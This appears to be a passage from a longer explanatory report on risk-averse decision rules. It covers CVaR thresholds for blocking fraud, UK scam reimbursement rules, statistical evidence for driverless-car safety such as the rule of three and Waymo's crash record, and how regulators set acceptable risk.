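Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters test a shop's defences and then place orders just below the threshold that triggers an investigation. When FraudFox updates its model, it therefore gives recent orders a weight that falls exponentially with their distance from the threshold, so it learns fastest where fraudsters are most likely to place orders. Amazon's losses from missed fraud in that part of its system fell visibly after it introduced FraudFox, but Butler and colleagues don't say by how much.

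If a rule treats each payment separately, a thief can also easily exploit it by splitting a large payment into small ones. Suppose a stolen account has a 3% fraud score. The bank checks a single payment of €5,000, because 3% is above the 0.1% threshold for that amount. If the thief instead sends fifty payments of €100 with the same score, all of them pass, because the threshold for each is 5%.

A bank can close this gap while staying risk-neutral. Its mistake was to treat the fifty payments as independent, when they are all fraudulent or all honest. Together they carry a 3% chance of losing €5,000, which is an average loss of €150, and one €5 check of the account would prevent most of it.

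CVaR calculated from past losses would not solve the problem of criminals adapting. As a further safeguard, Khadka and Das plan for the worst distribution within some distance of the estimated one. The designer then has to decide how far criminals could move the distribution, and a very cautious choice would again mean refusing more honest customers.

### Who pays for a successful fraud?

A loss of €5,000 hardly matters to a bank but can ruin a customer. In Brazil, the central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, mostly because criminals had already moved the rest. Where customers bear such losses, A in the threshold rule should be the harm to the customer, not just the amount lost.

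This may change the threshold less than one would expect. Suppose a customer's utility is the square root of their savings in euros. Losing €5,000 out of €6,000 then does as much harm as taking €1 from each of about 7,100 people with the same savings. If a check costs €5, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.07%. It would fall much further if the customer lost their home as a result, but the designer can include that harm in A too.

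Reimbursement rules address the same problem by shifting the loss to someone who can bear it. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. Since October 2024, payment firms in the UK have had to reimburse victims except in exceptional cases, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half (Payment Systems Regulator [PSR], 2026). Gross negligence by the customer is one exception, and the reimbursement limit is £85,000 (The Independent, *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*).

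If one customer in 10,000 loses £20,000 in a year, full reimbursement costs the bank £2 per customer. The bank can spread that cost over all its customers, so it has less need for a system that is risk-averse about each payment.

The rule also changes which payments a bank finds worth checking. A sending bank that never had to reimburse anyone would have no financial reason to check a £5,000 transfer, apart from its reputation. If it has to pay half the loss and a check costs £5, its threshold is 5/2,500, or 0.2%, twice what it would be if the bank bore the whole loss. But the receiving bank now also has a reason to act, for example by closing accounts that criminals use to collect money. Payment Expert (2025) reports the regulator's view that sharing the cost gives all firms a much stronger incentive to prevent scams.

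The incentive is weakest for the largest losses. On a transfer of £200,000, the sending bank is liable for at most £42,500, so its threshold is nearly five times what it would be if it bore the full loss. The victim may lose £115,000 unless the banks choose to pay more than they must. Large scams account for much of the money. Plenitude Consulting reports that investment scams made up 4% of cases but 25% of the value, so the average investment scam was about eight times as large as the average of the others.

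PSR data show that in the first year, firms returned 88% of the money victims claimed back, up from 66% in the same period a year earlier. That figure covers only claims that qualify for reimbursement. An evaluation the regulator commissioned, described in Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, found that the share rose from 54% to 65%. It also found that APP losses through the UK's main instant-transfer system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

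The full report, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), calls the requirement a significant reason that firms act against fraud, though not the only one.

It is less clear that the fall will last, because the evaluation covers only the first year. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier. These figures are not directly comparable with the evaluation's, because they come from the industry body UK Finance, which counts losses when a bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counts them when the scam happens. The PSR also warned in July 2026 that criminals were adapting.

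### Honest customers pay for caution

Catching more fraud usually means refusing more honest customers, and the value of honest sales blocked rises steeply. At 80% recall, Qu and colleagues' new system blocks about $65 of honest sales for every $100 of attempted fraud. At 90% recall, its precision is 35.92%, so it blocks about $160. The higher recall therefore stops another $10 of fraud but blocks another $95 of honest sales. If the firm loses a 10% margin on each refused sale, it loses about $9.50, which roughly cancels out the extra fraud stopped, not counting the annoyance to customers.

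An objective that leaves out the cost of blocking honest transfers makes a strict system look better than it is. Zeimarani and colleagues include this cost, which they assume to be 50 reais plus 2% of the amount for each honest transfer blocked. The real harm varies a great deal. A shopper who cannot buy shoes will probably use another card, whereas a tenant whose rent payment fails may face a penalty.

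Wrongful refusals can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose each customer makes 200 payments a year and the bank wrongly refuses 0.5% of all payments. That averages one refusal per customer a year, which most people would tolerate. But if all the refusals fall on 1% of customers, perhaps because they have new accounts or unusual spending habits, each of them has 100 payments refused, half of their total. A bank could apply CVaR here as well, by limiting the average number of wrongful refusals among the worst-affected 1% of customers, but it would first have to find out which of the payments it blocked were legitimate.

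## How is a system shown to be safe enough, and who sets the level?

A test drive of ordinary length will usually involve no fatal crash, even if the car is unsafe. The rule of three is the simplest way to interpret such a test. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean test, meaning n trials without a failure. If the failure rate is p, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The approximation equals 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, which makes p about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a clean test would be less than 5% likely.

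The 4% upper limit on severe low blood sugar in the insulin trial is 3 divided by the number of patients in the system's group, about 75. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are involved in at most one death per 100 million miles.

Even a fleet that meets this limit can easily fail the test. If its true rate is exactly one death per 100 million miles, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 22% if the true rate is half that, and to 74% if it is a tenth. A single death does not prove that the fleet is unsafe, but it raises the required distance to about 474 million miles.

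The rule also applies only if the trials resemble future use, so a million laps of an empty car park would provide little evidence of how safely a car drives on busy streets.

### Why 11 billion miles?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the record of American drivers in 2013.

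| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

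A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

The bottom row comes from the formula

miles = f × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − f))²,

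where h is the human rate and f is the fleet's rate. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of proving it. Without that second number, the requirement for deaths falls to about 5 billion miles, but the safer fleet would then fail the test half the time.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because the fleet would need 275 million even if nobody died. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. The well-known figure of 11 billion miles therefore applies only to a fleet slightly better than human drivers, and a much safer fleet would need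 far fewer miles to demonstrate its safety.

### What has Waymo's mileage settled?

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, well beyond the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock estimated it would take to show an injury rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's advantage is much larger than 20%, so it became statistically clear long before 161 million miles.

The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes mainly from the smaller of the two crash counts. In an example from Waymo, its cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one. The margin of error would be almost the same whether the human record covered 100 million miles or trillions, so the trillions of miles Americans drive each year do not make Waymo's record too small.

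It is still unsettled whether Waymo's fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Its total is close to the 275 million miles needed to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the crashes human drivers have, but they cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have.

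The human benchmark can also change. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, partly because some people drove more dangerously. Worse human driving could therefore let an autonomous fleet meet the standard sooner. At a rate of 1.37, the fleet would need only about 219 million miles without a death to match human drivers.

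Other companies' records are harder to judge than Waymo's. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that police would probably have recorded. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because only its mileage was available. That rate was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but it compares the mix of crash types, and without mileage it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than people do.

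### Events missing from the simulator

Simulation can cover far more miles than any fleet, but it includes only the kinds of events its model can produce. A simulator that omits policy B's catastrophe would return 100.1 on every run. Even after a billion runs, the estimated CVaR would be 100.1 at every level, while the true CVaR at 0.01% is −900.

CVaR also magnifies small errors in the simulated distribution. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use the bound

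error in CVaR ≤ (range of outcomes / α) × largest error in the cumulative probabilities,

which holds when the error in the probabilities is smaller than α. They apply it to a robot that is unsure of its own state, but the mathematics also covers a faulty simulator. Policy B's outcomes span about 1,000 points, and leaving out its catastrophe changes the probabilities by one in 10,000. At α = 1%, the bound is 10 points. That is exactly the difference between the simulated CVaR of 100.1 and the true 90.1. A lower α makes a test stricter on paper but more sensitive to whatever the simulator has wrong.

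*TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator meant to find dangers that nobody has listed. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate the paper uses for comparison. But the simulator gave the software the true state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test could not include any crash that starts with a camera missing a pedestrian. The crash rate is better evidence of faults in planning than of how often a real car would crash.

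### Making rare failures common

Even when a simulator can produce the relevant danger, it may rarely do so in ordinary runs. Importance sampling makes the danger more common in testing, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the increased frequency. Greenberg and colleagues used the same idea in training.

Suppose a car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car hits it in 2% of those cases. The crash rate is then 2 per million trips, and ordinary simulation would take about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

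With importance sampling, the tester makes the car ahead brake hard on half of all trips. In 10,000 test trips, this happens about 5,000 times and causes about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of

real probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 crashes per million trips, with a typical error of about 10%. The method needs only a five-thousandth as many trips.

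The 10% includes only the error from running a limited number of tests. The weight also depends on how often cars brake hard on real roads. If they brake hard on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is 10 per million, and more test trips would not correct the estimate.

A cause that the tester overlooks can distort the estimate as much. Suppose the car also hits pedestrians in dark clothing on 3 trips per million, all without hard braking, so the true total is 5 crashes per million trips. The simulator includes these pedestrians, but the tester does not make them more common. About 5,000 test trips have no hard braking, and the chance that at least one of them includes such a crash is about 1.5%.

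Nearly every test will therefore give an estimate of 2 crashes per million instead of 5, still with a reassuringly small margin of error. In the rare test that includes the pedestrian crash, that crash has a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to around 200 per million. The method is right on average over many tests, but the company will probably run only one and get an estimate that is far too low.

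If the simulator has no such pedestrians, every test will miss them. Pariente and Indelman's guarantees require the sampling distribution to cover every state that matters and not make any too rare. The overlooked pedestrian meets that condition because it is still half as common in testing as in reality, but 10,000 trips are too few to find it.

### How much do clean miles add?

No company relies on mileage alone, and nobody would put a car on the road without many earlier precautions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that the useful question is how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence people already had.

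Suppose that after testing, engineers are 90% confident that a fleet's death rate is 0.1 per 100 million miles, but see a 10% chance that it is 2. The fleet has a 90% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death if the lower rate is correct, and a 14% chance if the higher rate is. If it drives that far without a death, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 10% to 1.6%.

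This is strong evidence from a third of the distance the rule of three would require. But if the earlier tests had left an even chance that the fleet was bad, the same miles would leave a 13% chance that it was. How many miles can be saved therefore depends on how good the earlier evidence is, and that evidence may come from a simulator that leaves out some events.

### New software and new cities

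All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version of its software would take 18 months to drive the 300 million miles required by the rule of three, and the company would probably have replaced that version by then.

Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions. It says that splitting the data would make comparisons less precise, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it can hide a bad update.

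Waymo's cars have had about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. If a new version had such crashes at ten times Waymo's past rate, it would have about two in its first 20 million miles. The combined record for all versions would then be about five in 291 million miles, which is still more than 90% below the human rate.

Injury crashes of all kinds give an earlier warning than fatal crashes alone. In 2 million miles, a software version as safe as the earlier ones would have about 1.3 injury crashes, while one that drove like an average person would have about 7.5. A company could therefore catch many bad updates by releasing them to a few cars first. But this check would miss a fault that causes no minor crashes before the first fatal one.

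Safety evidence is also weaker when a system moves to a new place. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles, so no single figure can predict the reduction in the next city. Its earlier results came from cities with little snow and excluded freeway driving. In mid-2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, which gets snow, and on Dallas freeways. It had also begun testing a new car model and planned services in London and Munich.

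Medical software has the same problem with updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, including the tests that each new version must pass. Updates that follow the plan don't need a full review, but the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw.

### Who sets the limit?

In research papers, the engineers usually choose α or the failure limit. Official rules differ in how much of that decision they leave to the company.

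| Rule | Standard | Who chooses the number? |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent human driver | The manufacturer argues its case to the authorities |
| EU and US rules for medical devices | Benefits outweigh risks | The manufacturer argues its case, and a regulator or certification body judges riskier devices |
| Basel standard for market risk | Capital based on expected shortfall at 97.5% | The Basel Committee |
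| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Remaining risk is acceptable | The provider, before testing |

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, credible test tools and continuous monitoring after release. They must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US support the rules.

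The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules did not prescribe a single performance figure. A meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

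National rules also set no numerical limit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal regulator relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

A competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo compares its cars with the average because nobody has good data on how many miles unimpaired people drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If nearly all miles are driven sober, removing those crashes would lower the human rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the rule of three, a system would then need to drive about 470 million miles instead of 275 million.

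*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a limit of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles, doubles the required test distance as a safety margin, and arrives at 844 million miles. Because a stricter limit requires more miles, whoever sets it also decides how long the public must wait for proof.

EU law allows medical devices to carry risks that are reasonable given the benefit to patients, and the FDA asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA can also consider how much risk patients are willing to accept. Software that recommended the stronger treatment in the earlier survival example could pass such a test, while a limit on CVaR at 10% could rule it out.

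### Where a regulator did choose a tail measure

The Basel Committee's final standard for market risk, revised in 2019, replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is CVaR at 2.5%. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. When losses have heavier tails, expected shortfall is higher, so banks must hold more capital against rare large losses. It is about 11% higher for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed losses.

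The standard still uses value at risk to check banks' models, because counting the days when losses exceed a threshold is easier than verifying the average size of the worst losses. At the 99% level, a good model should have about 2.5 such days in 250. The Committee places a model with ten or more in its red zone.

The Basel rules treat fraud as an operational risk, separate from trading losses. The capital a bank must hold for operational risk depends on its income and, in many countries, on its average operational losses over the past ten years. The rules use a tail measure for trading losses but an average for fraud, although Chen and Wang's estimates suggest that operational losses can have tails so heavy that a ten-year average is unreliable.

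The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and to test their systems against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud system is therefore normally exempt from these duties, even if it repeatedly blocks the same honest customers. Cars are also largely exempt, because the EU regulates vehicles separately.

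None of the high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original Act, those products included many medical devices.

### Does any rule require a risk-averse objective?

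These rules require evidence about outcomes, a process to manage risk or, in banking, enough capital to absorb losses. None of them requires a risk-averse training objective, so a bank may train a trading system to maximise average profit if it holds the required capital.

The capital rule can still make the bank risk-averse. A bank that uses its own models must normally hold at least 1.5 times its expected shortfall. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, each €1 million of expected shortfall costs it €150,000 a year. A bank that maximises average profit after this cost is in effect maximising

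average profit − 0.15 × expected shortfall,

which combines the average with CVaR. The UK's reimbursement rule for scams also works through the bank's costs.

Regulators have good reason not to prescribe the training objective. In the Driving Game, the standard CVaR method did worse than risk-neutral training even when judged by CVaR. A company could also satisfy a rule that required CVaR by choosing a mild α, or by training in a simulator that lacks the relevant dangers.

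For the rarest failures, however, evidence about outcomes may arrive only after people have died, so an authority has to judge how the system works. A manufacturer could cite a risk-averse objective in its safety case, but it would have to show that the reward accounts for harm to people outside the car, that the simulator includes the main causes of serious crashes, and that the α chosen for CVaR is small enough to focus on events as rare as a fatal crash, which 1% is not.

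The people exposed to the risk have little direct say in these decisions. A pedestrian can't choose the acceptance criteria of a passing car, and few people would understand α. A limit in deaths or serious injuries per 100 million miles would be easier for the public to debate. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, with pilot programmes and scheduled safety reviews. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) likewise calls the UN rules a beginning, not the final validation of the technology.
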